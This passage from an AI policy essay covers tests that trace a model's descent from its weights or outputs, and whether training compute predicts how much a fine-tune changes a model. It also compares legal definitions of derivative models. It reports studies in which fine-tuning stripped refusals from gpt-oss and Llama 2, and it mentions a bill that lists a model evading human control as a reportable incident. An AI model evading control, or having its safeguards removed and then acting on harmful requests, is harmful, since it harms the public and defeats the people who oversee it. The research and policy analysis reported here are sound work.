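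### What survives, and what the tests confuse

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports the best recent results. Its method compares how two models represent the same words, then calculates how likely the resemblance would be by chance. In the February 2026 version, the method classified every pair of models correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark where four older methods scored between 81.2% and 99.6%. It also found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, two separately trained models with similar designs.

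| Change to the model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 750 billion more tokens of training | Zhu and colleagues | Related, with a negligible p-value |
| Pruning Llama 3.1 from 8 billion weights to 1 billion | Zhang and Goldstein | Related, p = 10^-6,918 |
| New tokenizer, then 12 billion tokens of retraining | Zhang and Goldstein | Related, p = 10^-20,806 |
| 4-bit compression of Mistral 7B | *modelDNA* | Similarity of 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model |
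| Merging three fine-tunes | *modelDNA* | Recovered the published proportions to within 0.011 |
| Distillation into separate weights | All of these | No link to find |

Pruning defeats some older fingerprints. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares patterns in the models' attention layers, reports similarity of at least 0.9879 for every pruned model tested, including cases where older weight-based scores collapsed.

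In principle, it is simple to work out which models were merged and in what proportions. Each of Alder-M's weights, for example, is the average of the corresponding weights in Alder-F and Alder-C. *modelDNA* fits the proportions that best explain about 500,000 sampled weights, but someone has to supply a list of possible parents. When the list for one model included its grandparents but not its parent, the fit gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry rather than the proportions used in a merge.

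*modelDNA* reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in its main benchmark and linked none of 107 unrelated pairs, but a true error rate of almost 3% could still produce no errors in 107 tries. Wei and colleagues found no stated parent for about 1.8 million Hugging Face models. At an error rate of 1%, comparing each of them with one unrelated base model would produce about 18,000 false matches.

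Some of the most important legal distinctions are hard to see in the weights. *modelDNA* can't reliably tell a 4-bit copy from a light fine-tune, because rounding and light training change the weights by similar amounts. It classed one real fine-tune of Llama 2 as a compressed copy. Chinese regulators generally require a new filing for a fine-tune, so the difference between Alder-Q and Alder-F could decide whether a company has complied.

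The tests also don't usually identify the exact checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues can't tell a parent from a sibling, and given three related models, Zhang and Goldstein can't tell which two are closest. If a startup's model matches Alder, the startup may have begun with Alder, with Alder-F, or with a checkpoint saved a week before Alder's release. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to separate models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series. A rule that names one checkpoint would need this distinction, unlike a rule that covers everything descended from Alder's training run.

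### Testing the answers

When a company offers a model only through an interface, outsiders have to infer its origin from its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, and record only the first token of each answer. They test whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

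Suppose the suspect agrees with Alder on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts (40%) and with the closest control on 900 (30%). The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the gap is roughly eight standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. If the figures were 33% and 32%, the gap would be less than one standard error and the test would not detect a difference. When there are several controls, each comparison must meet a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

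Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80–90% of the real links. 500 prompts gave similar accuracy when they were chosen to be more informative. Using more random prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false links, because the test picked up small resemblances unrelated to descent. The 5% figure accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for other reasons models might agree. For example, two medical models may agree unusually often because they do the same job.

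The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With four controls picked at random, only 55% of the reported links were real on one benchmark, and fewer than 10% on the other. The models were small, with at most 4 billion weights, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues found a simpler comparison of outputs unreliable. CodeLlama's answers differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the original Llama's did, even though the original Llama was trained separately. An output test therefore seems a reasonable basis for demanding to see the weights, but weak proof by itself.

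*Stemma* (2026) considers a tester who can see the original model's probabilities for each next token but only the text the suspect model produces. Alder's developer would be in that position if it suspected a rival's online service.

Developers can also prepare for a dispute by planting a fingerprint, which means training a model before release to answer certain secret questions in a recognisable way. *KinGuard* (2026) found that light fine-tuning completely erased one early fingerprint and that merging quickly erased two. Its own fingerprint, which uses planted knowledge instead of a fixed phrase, survived four kinds of merging almost 100% of the time. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports perfect detection across three model families and four merging methods when the fingerprinted model made up 40% of the merge. These methods don't help with models released without a fingerprint.

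### Can anyone identify a student's teacher?

Tests on weights can't detect distillation, and Zhu and colleagues define a student like Dune as independent of its teacher. Their test would link DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to Meta's Llama but not to R1.

The student's writing may contain some evidence of its teacher. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Somin Wadhwa and colleagues tried to pick a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Shared word sequences were unreliable clues, but students tended to copy their teachers' grammatical patterns. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues studied teachers that watermark their text by slightly favouring certain words. They could detect training on such text with high confidence even when it made up only 5% of the student's training data.

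The first method works only if the right teacher is on the list, and the second only if the teacher's answers were already watermarked. Neither can easily show whether the student's developer collected the answers deliberately or found them on the web. The teacher's access logs are better evidence of that.

### Did Huawei's Pangu come from Qwen?

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub in which it accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, which means turning an ordinary model into a larger one with many specialised blocks and then training it further.

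*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the weights in each attention layer vary, plots the result from the first layer to the last, and calculates the correlation between two models' curves. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations for the four types of attention weights were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in known derivatives, including a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

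TMTPost (2025) reported a second piece of evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". An anonymous person claiming to work at Huawei also alleged on GitHub that the company had used other developers' models to catch up with rivals, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab said it had trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips and had used some open-source code, labelled as the licences required. Reused code could explain the copyright notice even if no weights were reused. The passages that news outlets quoted don't explain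 the correlation.

The correlation is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so each curve has only 48 points, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike. Zhu and colleagues can calculate how often chance would produce their result, but nobody knows how often two unrelated models would reach 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family, which the paper treats as separately developed, scored as high as 0.9. The paper is also careless in places, giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

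The method scored 99.6% on LeaFBench in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But they note that the benchmark lacks some kinds of derivative, including enlarged models. Upcycling enlarges a model, so the score doesn't show whether the method works on upcycled models.

HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. The paper lists six authors, but TMTPost described a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. According to *modelDNA*, no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models of "unclear origin" in February 2026. Huawei could have helped settle the dispute by giving an outside examiner its early checkpoints and training logs.

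Even proof that Pangu was derived from Qwen2.5-14B might have had little legal effect. Qwen2.5-14B's licence allows reuse with attribution. Pangu uses about 16 billion weights for each token, so training it on 13 trillion tokens took roughly 1.2×10^24 FLOP. That is almost 80% of the compute used to train Qwen2.5-14B, well over the one-third limit in the EU guidelines, so Huawei would be the provider of a new model whether or not it had started from Qwen. A ban on everything derived from Qwen, however, would cover Pangu only if the disputed claim of descent were true.

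### Does an interface serve the model it names?

Many companies sell access to open-weight models on their own servers, and a customer who pays for Alder might get Alder-Q instead. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the weights, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than random variation would explain. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models.

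In the summer of 2024, researchers checked 31 commercial services that offered four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released. Compression or different software settings can also change a model's answers, so a mismatch doesn't prove fraud. Will Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on a model's text output often miss compressed copies.

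Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare with, so they can only check whether the service has changed since they last looked. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Timothée Chauvin and colleagues do this by repeatedly requesting a single token and recording the probabilities the service reports. They could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. The method could show that the model behind a dated label had changed, but not that it was the right checkpoint to begin with. To check that, a regulator would have to compare the hash of the files on the developer's servers with a hash recorded earlier, and confirm that the service uses those files to answer customers.

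## Is training compute a good measure of how much a derivative has changed?

Proof that a model descends from Alder isn't enough to determine which duties come with it, so the EU's guidelines and California's vetoed SB 1047 also count the compute the modifier used. Both rely on the assumption that a change made with little compute leaves a model's abilities and risks roughly the same. DeepSeek's own accounts for V3 and R1 are a good test of this.

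### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which cost $5.58 million at $2 an hour. In September 2025, in material published with its Nature paper, it reported that turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours and cost $294,000, or 5.3% of the cost of V3.

| Test | V3 (December 2024) | R1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 40.6 |
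| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 12.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 7.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 2.3 |

The gains are very uneven, and scores on general knowledge changed little. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the V3 in the table had already had some fine-tuning. R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1, avoids this problem because DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training that took 3.6% of V3's GPU-hours.

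These shares measure GPU-hours, not operations. During reinforcement learning, much of the time goes to generating answers, which usually uses less of the chips' capacity than ordinary training does, so the share in FLOP is probably lower. Both cost figures leave out failed experiments, but a company that copied a published recipe wouldn't have to repeat those.

If another company had done the same to V3, it would have used less than a sixth of the compute at which the EU treats a modifier as a provider. It would also have stayed under the 25% threshold in SB 1047's June draft.

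Much smaller amounts of training can matter too. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on 1,000 examples from Gemini took about 7 GPU-hours. At the speed assumed for Alder, that is 10^19 FLOP, roughly 0.0003% of the compute behind the original Qwen model. Yet the model's score on AIME 2024, a test with only 30 problems, nearly doubled. If compute measured change, this fine-tune should have had less than a ten-thousandth of the effect of R1-Zero's training. It needed so little compute because Google had already developed the reasoning that the examples contained.

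### How much does later training add?

Researchers often express an improvement in method as a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C ÷ f(C) to match the performance the old method reaches with compute C. If a new method could match Alder with 2.5×10^25 FLOP instead of 2×10^26, the gain would be 8. The gain can depend on C, so a figure measured on small models may be wrong for large ones.

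In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues applied the idea to post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training. They estimated that most of the techniques they studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The techniques also included better prompts and tools, so some of the gains involved no change to the weights.

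More recent estimates are mostly of progress per year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training makes models three times as efficient each year, on top of a more than tenfold annual rise in effective pre-training compute. It adds that nearly all the post-training techniques with published measurements date from 2022 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) doesn't separate post-training from other progress. In its direct estimates, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of between 2 and 400 each year, with a median of about 10. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable".

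None of these figures would let a regulator look up what 10^22 FLOP does to a particular model. But even the rough ones are a problem for a limit set as a fraction of the original compute. Suppose methods improve tenfold in a year. A company that trains Alder further a year after its release can use up to 6.7×10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider in the EU. With the newer methods, that could be worth 6.7×10^26 FLOP of the kind of training Alder had, more than three times what its developer did. (Gains in training from scratch may not carry over fully to further training of an old model.)

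Anthropic and OpenAI have recently published figures that separate pre-training from what follows. The measure they use is pretraining loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, sets out Anthropic's figures; he is the company's chief science officer. The Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives these numbers from his charts, with ability measured on an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks:

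| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within one company. The three Claude models started out equally good and still differ by 10 points. GPT-4.5 started out better than o3 and ended up 12 points behind it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from the same OpenAI data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The table doesn't show how much compute the later stages took, so it is evidence that later training can add a lot, but not that it can do so with little compute.

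In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that pre-training creates a model's abilities and that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers some support for this. It estimates the best performance that post-trained models reach at a given level of pre-training compute, and finds that this rises consistently with compute, while the scores of models that have only been pre-trained often don't.

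If Pachocki is right, the compute behind the base model is a fair guide to what a derivative could be capable of, and a hobbyist can't fine-tune a tiny model into a dangerous one. But the modifier's own compute is still a poor guide to what changed. For most purposes, an ability is new if nobody could use it before the fine-tune and anyone can use it afterwards, whether the training created it or uncovered it.

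### Safeguards are cheaper to remove than abilities are to add

OpenAI tested the effects of further training on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that some further training cut the larger model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, while the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training that improved its biology and removed the refusals, it scored above human experts.

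Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 harmless instructions and answers. Llama 2 7B Chat then complied with 16.1% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 31.8%, up from 5.5%. If the examples averaged 150 tokens, the Llama fine-tune used about 0.0004% of the model's original training compute. Newer models may lose less of their safety training this way, but the gpt-oss result suggests that people can still remove it deliberately.

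Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of an open model doesn't carry over to its derivatives. That seems right for refusals. How much it matters depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, and on that question the gpt-oss study is the best evidence for the compute cut-offs.

### The gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss-120b by training it for harm. They assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking competitions.

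Neither version reached the level that OpenAI calls "High", which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version beat OpenAI's o3, a model below that level, by one point on one internal test and did worse on the rest. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that neither version had reached High.

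This is a serious attempt at a worst case by people with better tools than most attackers have, and it suggests that a small fine-tune of the same model would add even less. But it has limits:

- OpenAI was testing its own model before deciding whether to release it.
- The researchers used a nearly finished checkpoint, not the final one, and didn't give rival open models the same training. The second choice probably makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison than it should.
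- "Below High" describes where the model ended up. A stronger base model could cross the line with the same extra training.

The attacker's budget wasn't small either. OpenAI says training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An attacker who spent $1.4 million at that rate would reach the EU's one-third limit. So a company could become the provider of a new model in the EU by training gpt-oss to roughly the level of o3 in biology, while a company that turned V3 into R1 would have no duties.

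The models' earlier training may explain why the two results differ. DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a base model that had been through no reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a lot of it, so Wallace and colleagues expected targeted improvements rather than dramatic ones. The gain from further compute seems to depend on how much ability earlier training has left unused, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

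### Why regulators count compute anyway

Before a company starts a fine-tune, it can work out how much compute the training will take, and so whether it will have legal duties. It couldn't know this in advance if the duties depended on a test of the finished model, because the result is hard to predict.

Testing everything would also be expensive. Hugging Face had about 514,000 declared fine-tunes and adapters in February 2026, counting some models twice. Testing them all for safety at $1,000 each would cost more than $500 million. Most are probably harmless, since people make them for ordinary tasks and hardly anyone downloads them. A compute limit exempts nearly all of them at no cost, but it also exempts the few made to be harmful, because those usually take just as little compute to make.

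*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. Toh and Jain argue that a large amount of compute should be enough to bring a model under stricter rules, but a small amount shouldn't be enough to keep it out. Under the one-third rule, however, a modifier below the limit normally has no duties.

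### Frontier models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. He also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above that figure, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories use a lot of compute on experiments, and no law counts that compute towards a model's total.

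A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, however capable it is. Its developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report before releasing it, or report a critical safety incident that involves only that model. Any duties the developer has for a larger model, even one it keeps in-house, don't extend to the smaller one.

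The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes post-training. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Mythos, Fable and perhaps Opus 5.5 could still be above 10^26 FLOP. In that case, the state laws would still cover Anthropic's strongest models, but perhaps not for long. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient, so a new model could match it with 10^26 FLOP.

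His earlier guesses also show how little outsiders know. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3×10^26 and now thinks several of them were below the threshold.

Many questions about fine-tunes never come up if the original model falls below the compute threshold. Suppose a company publishes Rowan, a model that is better than Alder at everything, including hacking, but took only 9×10^25 FLOP to train. Under the state laws, Alder is a frontier model and so, by the usual count, is any trivial fine-tune of it. Rowan isn't a frontier model, and neither is a fine-tune that removes its refusals, unless the extra training takes at least 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047's categories of derivative wouldn't have included that fine-tune either, because each began with a copy of a covered model.

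The EU is less exposed because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it. Since June, Anthropic has wanted US rules for large developers to use 10^25 as well, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes its training is more efficient than theirs. The lower threshold would cover Rowan but would have missed R1, whose training took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP even including all of V3's. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, moving the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for one year of progress.

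## Would another kind of definition work better?

Lowering a compute threshold helps for a while, but the definition still depends on compute. Legislators could instead draw on laws on firearms and plant varieties, which have long had to deal with near copies of a named thing, or on alternatives that several authors have proposed for AI.

### "Copies or duplicates" of a named gun

In September 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semi-automatic firearms for ten years. The definition, which survives as a repealed paragraph in the United States Code's *18 U.S.C.A. § 921*, picked out guns in several ways. Each has a counterpart for AI models:

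| How the act picked out guns | Example from the act | A similar rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| One model's name | "Colt AR-15" | Alder |
| A name and all its versions | "Avtomat Kalashnikovs (all models)" | Every release called Alder |
| Copies of a named gun | "copies or duplicates of the firearms in any caliber" | Renamed and perhaps compressed copies of Alder |
| Likeness to a named gun | "such as (or similar to) the Street Sweeper" | Models similar to Alder |
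| Features | A rifle that takes a detachable magazine and has two of five military features | Models above a compute limit or test score |

Congress also exempted roughly 650 firearms by name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Assault Weapons Ban*.

The phrase "copies or duplicates" in the federal assault weapons ban turned out to cover very little. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study for the Justice Department, reports that federal officials emphasised exact copies. Legislators had dropped a ban on "substantial substitutes" while drafting the act, which supports the officials' reading.

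Manufacturers therefore had to change only a few parts. Congress had banned Intratec's TEC-9 pistol by name, so the company removed the threaded barrel and the barrel shroud and sold the result as the AB-10, short for "after ban". It still accepted the TEC-9's 32-round magazines. Colt sold an AR-15 without the flash hider, threaded barrel or bayonet mount. It could keep the pistol grip because the features test covered only rifles with at least two military features. By 2004 more than 40 companies were selling such guns, according to the Violence Policy Center's *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons*. The centre, which campaigns for gun control, estimated that manufacturers had made over a million since 1994.

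Koper and colleagues found that the banned weapons' share of gun crime fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities they studied, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. They found no clear decline in the use of assault rifles, partly because the legal substitutes were so similar. Until at least the late 1990s, crimes with other guns that had large magazines offset the overall decline. The act's wording was only one reason for these modest results. The act also exempted about 1.5 million weapons that people already owned, and in most studies the banned guns accounted for only about 2% of gun crime before 1994.

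Congress let the ban expire in 2004, but Massachusetts kept the same definition in state law. *Enforcing the Massachusetts Assault Weapons Ban*, from the state Attorney General's Office, estimates that dealers there sold 10,000 copycat weapons in 2015. In July 2016 Attorney General Maura Healey announced a broader reading of the definition. A gun that could take a detachable magazine would count as a copy if its internal working parts were substantially similar to a named gun's, or if the two guns had interchangeable receivers (the part that houses the firing mechanism).

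The gun lobby group NRA-ILA complained in *Massachusetts Attorney General Unilaterally Bans Thousands of Previously Legal Guns* (2016) that this was unintelligible. The state's own public safety secretary, Bennett (2016), wrote to Healey within a week that there was "a great deal of uncertainty" about which weapons she meant. The legislature still wrote both tests into the statute in 2024.

If a law about Alder used the federal reading, it would cover a renamed copy but not Alder-F, another company's light fine-tune of Alder. The Massachusetts tests would probably cover Alder-F, which has Alder's architecture and nearly the same weights. Many adapters made for Alder would probably also work with Alder-F, much as one rifle can take another's receiver.

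The comparison fails in two ways. Removing a bayonet mount leaves a rifle about as dangerous as before, whereas a small fine-tune can make a model dangerous. Gun manufacturers also need a federal licence, so officials know who they are and can examine what they sell, but anyone who downloads Alder can fine-tune it in private.

### Essentially derived plant varieties

A breeder who registers a new plant variety gets the exclusive right to sell it, but other breeders may use it to develop varieties of their own. This once allowed someone to find a mutant of a protected rose with slightly different petals and sell it as a new variety. The members of UPOV, the international union for the protection of plant varieties, dealt with the problem when they revised their convention in 1991. Under Article 14(5), a variety is "essentially derived" from an initial variety if it meets three conditions:

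- It is predominantly derived from the initial variety, directly or through another variety, and keeps the essential characteristics that come from the initial variety's genes.
- It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
- It otherwise conforms to the initial variety in those characteristics, apart from differences that result from the act of derivation.

The second breeder can still register the new variety but needs the first breeder's permission to sell it. Someone who derives a third variety from the second also needs only the first breeder's permission, so the number of permissions required doesn't grow with each generation.

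Breeders use DNA as evidence of derivation. A laboratory checks which of several hundred genetic markers each plant has, then divides the number that both have by the number that at least one has. If two lettuces share 480 markers and another 20 appear in only one of them, their similarity is 480 ÷ 500 = 0.96. The seed industry's guidelines for lettuce disputes set the threshold at this figure. Above it, the second breeder has to show that their variety was not derived from the first. For perennial ryegrass, whose varieties are genetically mixed populations, the threshold is 0.60. A similarity threshold for AI models would probably also have to vary with the kind of model.

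DNA doesn't always settle the matter. The Israeli breeder Danziger claimed that Blancanieves, a white-flowered gypsophila sold by the Dutch company Astée, was essentially derived from its own variety, Million Stars. DNA tests showed that the two were very similar, but in 2009 the appeal court in The Hague ruled for Astée because the plants differed in many visible characteristics. An Israeli court considering the same two varieties gave more weight to the DNA and ruled for Danziger.

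UPOV revised its guidance in 2023 and moved closer to a test of descent. A variety made from a single parent, for example by mutation or gene editing, now generally counts as predominantly derived from that parent, and the guidance sets no fixed limit on how many differences the derivation may cause. The guidance isn't binding, but the change suggests that three decades of comparing plants had not produced a workable test of similarity.

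Alder-F would be essentially derived from Alder under this approach. Its maker would need permission from Alder's developer, but an open licence already gives that permission, so the rule would change nothing in practice. Plant law divides income between breeders, so the first breeder has a financial reason to look for copies, but nobody has the same reason to look for dangerous fine-tunes of a free model. A distilled model like Dune has no counterpart in plant breeding, because it gets its abilities from Alder without inheriting its weights.

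### Regulating the developer

A law could instead apply to companies and let them define what counts as a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Banks and insurers already work under such rules, because their products change too quickly for a law to describe each one.

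Such a developer might have to report at regular intervals whether it had found dangerous new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying. It might also have to report any major decision likely to increase capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that under such a scheme "nothing of legal significance turns on drawing the boundaries between different models", so a regulator wouldn't need to know whether Fable 5.2 was the same model as Fable 5.

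A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that thresholds based on company size may catch large firms that are only exploring AI. A trigger based on AI spending mostly avoids this, since a supermarket chain that spent $28,000 on a fine-tune would fall far below it.

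More seriously, dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend much less. Alder-C, the long continuation of Alder's training, cost $111 million in compute, so its maker could be well below the $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might be inadequate if models behind the frontier became highly dangerous. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They recommend strengthening critical infrastructure against attack rather than restricting who may possess a model, because such restrictions would threaten personal liberty and might not work.

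Their scheme therefore does nothing about a fine-tune that a stranger makes after Alder's weights are public, but it could require Alder's developer to report the decision to publish those weights.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, combines both kinds of trigger. It would impose its main duties on a "large frontier developer", which must have trained a model above a compute threshold and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

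Spending therefore narrows which developers are covered but can't bring in a company whose models all fall below the compute threshold. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though developers can now build frontier models with less compute than state laws require for coverage. The bill copies California's wording on later modifications, so it is no clearer than California's law about whose compute counts.

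Its definition of "substantial modification" is more useful. It covers significant changes to how a developer deploys a model, if those changes call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and includes releasing the weights as an example. Publishing Alder's weights could therefore count as a substantial modification even though the weights hadn't changed.

### Triggers based on capability

A capability trigger applies to a model because of what the model can do, so in principle it covers a dangerous fine-tune however little the training cost. The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June 2026, would have the Commerce Secretary set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that meet them. A covered developer would have seven days to report events such as a model evading human control, a theft of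 weights, or the discovery that a model could substantially help with biological weapons.

The bill expressly includes some modifiers. A "covered model developer" is anyone who develops or trains a covered model, or who substantially modifies one in a way that the Secretary determines "causes the model to meet a threshold". The second part is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose the Secretary designates Alder because it is good at hacking:

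- Alder-F inherits Alder's hacking ability and adds legal knowledge. Its maker hasn't caused it to meet any threshold.
- Another company trains Alder on biology until it crosses a separate threshold for biological weapons. That company is covered.
- A third company starts with a model just below every threshold and pushes it over one. The second part doesn't apply, because the original wasn't a covered model. The company may still be covered as the developer of a new model, but only if the Secretary designates the result.

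How the definition treats a fine-tune that removes refusals depends on how the Secretary tests models. If the Secretary tested models with their refusals in place, as in the biology test on which OpenAI's released gpt-oss scored zero, removing them could push a model over a threshold. If the tests bypassed refusals, the original model would already have met the threshold, so the person who modified it would not have caused it to do so.

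Ball and Ramakrishnan object that capability triggers give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Moran's bill reduces this problem by barring the government from using a developer's reports to regulate or take enforcement action against that developer, except to check compliance with the reporting rules or respond to a threat. But the duty to report begins only when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, and a hobbyist who never tests a fine-tune is unlikely to know. The government could test models itself, but not hundreds of thousands of fine-tunes, so it would need an easier way to choose which ones to test.

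A definition could be based on popularity. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 8094*, the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would cover a model that met any of four conditions: potentially dangerous performance, 10 million monthly users, 10 million monthly downloads, or 10^26 training operations. The download test could cover a very popular fine-tune even if it cost little to train, but it would miss one that a small criminal group kept to itself.

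*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the current best. Like any moving benchmark, this definition would eventually stop covering a dangerous fine-tune, even though the fine-tune hadn't changed.

### Duties shared along the chain

A law could divide the duties for Alder-F between Alder's developer and the modifier, instead of holding only one of them responsible. The EU AI Act already does this for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Choi and colleagues explain that a third party that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, but the original provider must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail.

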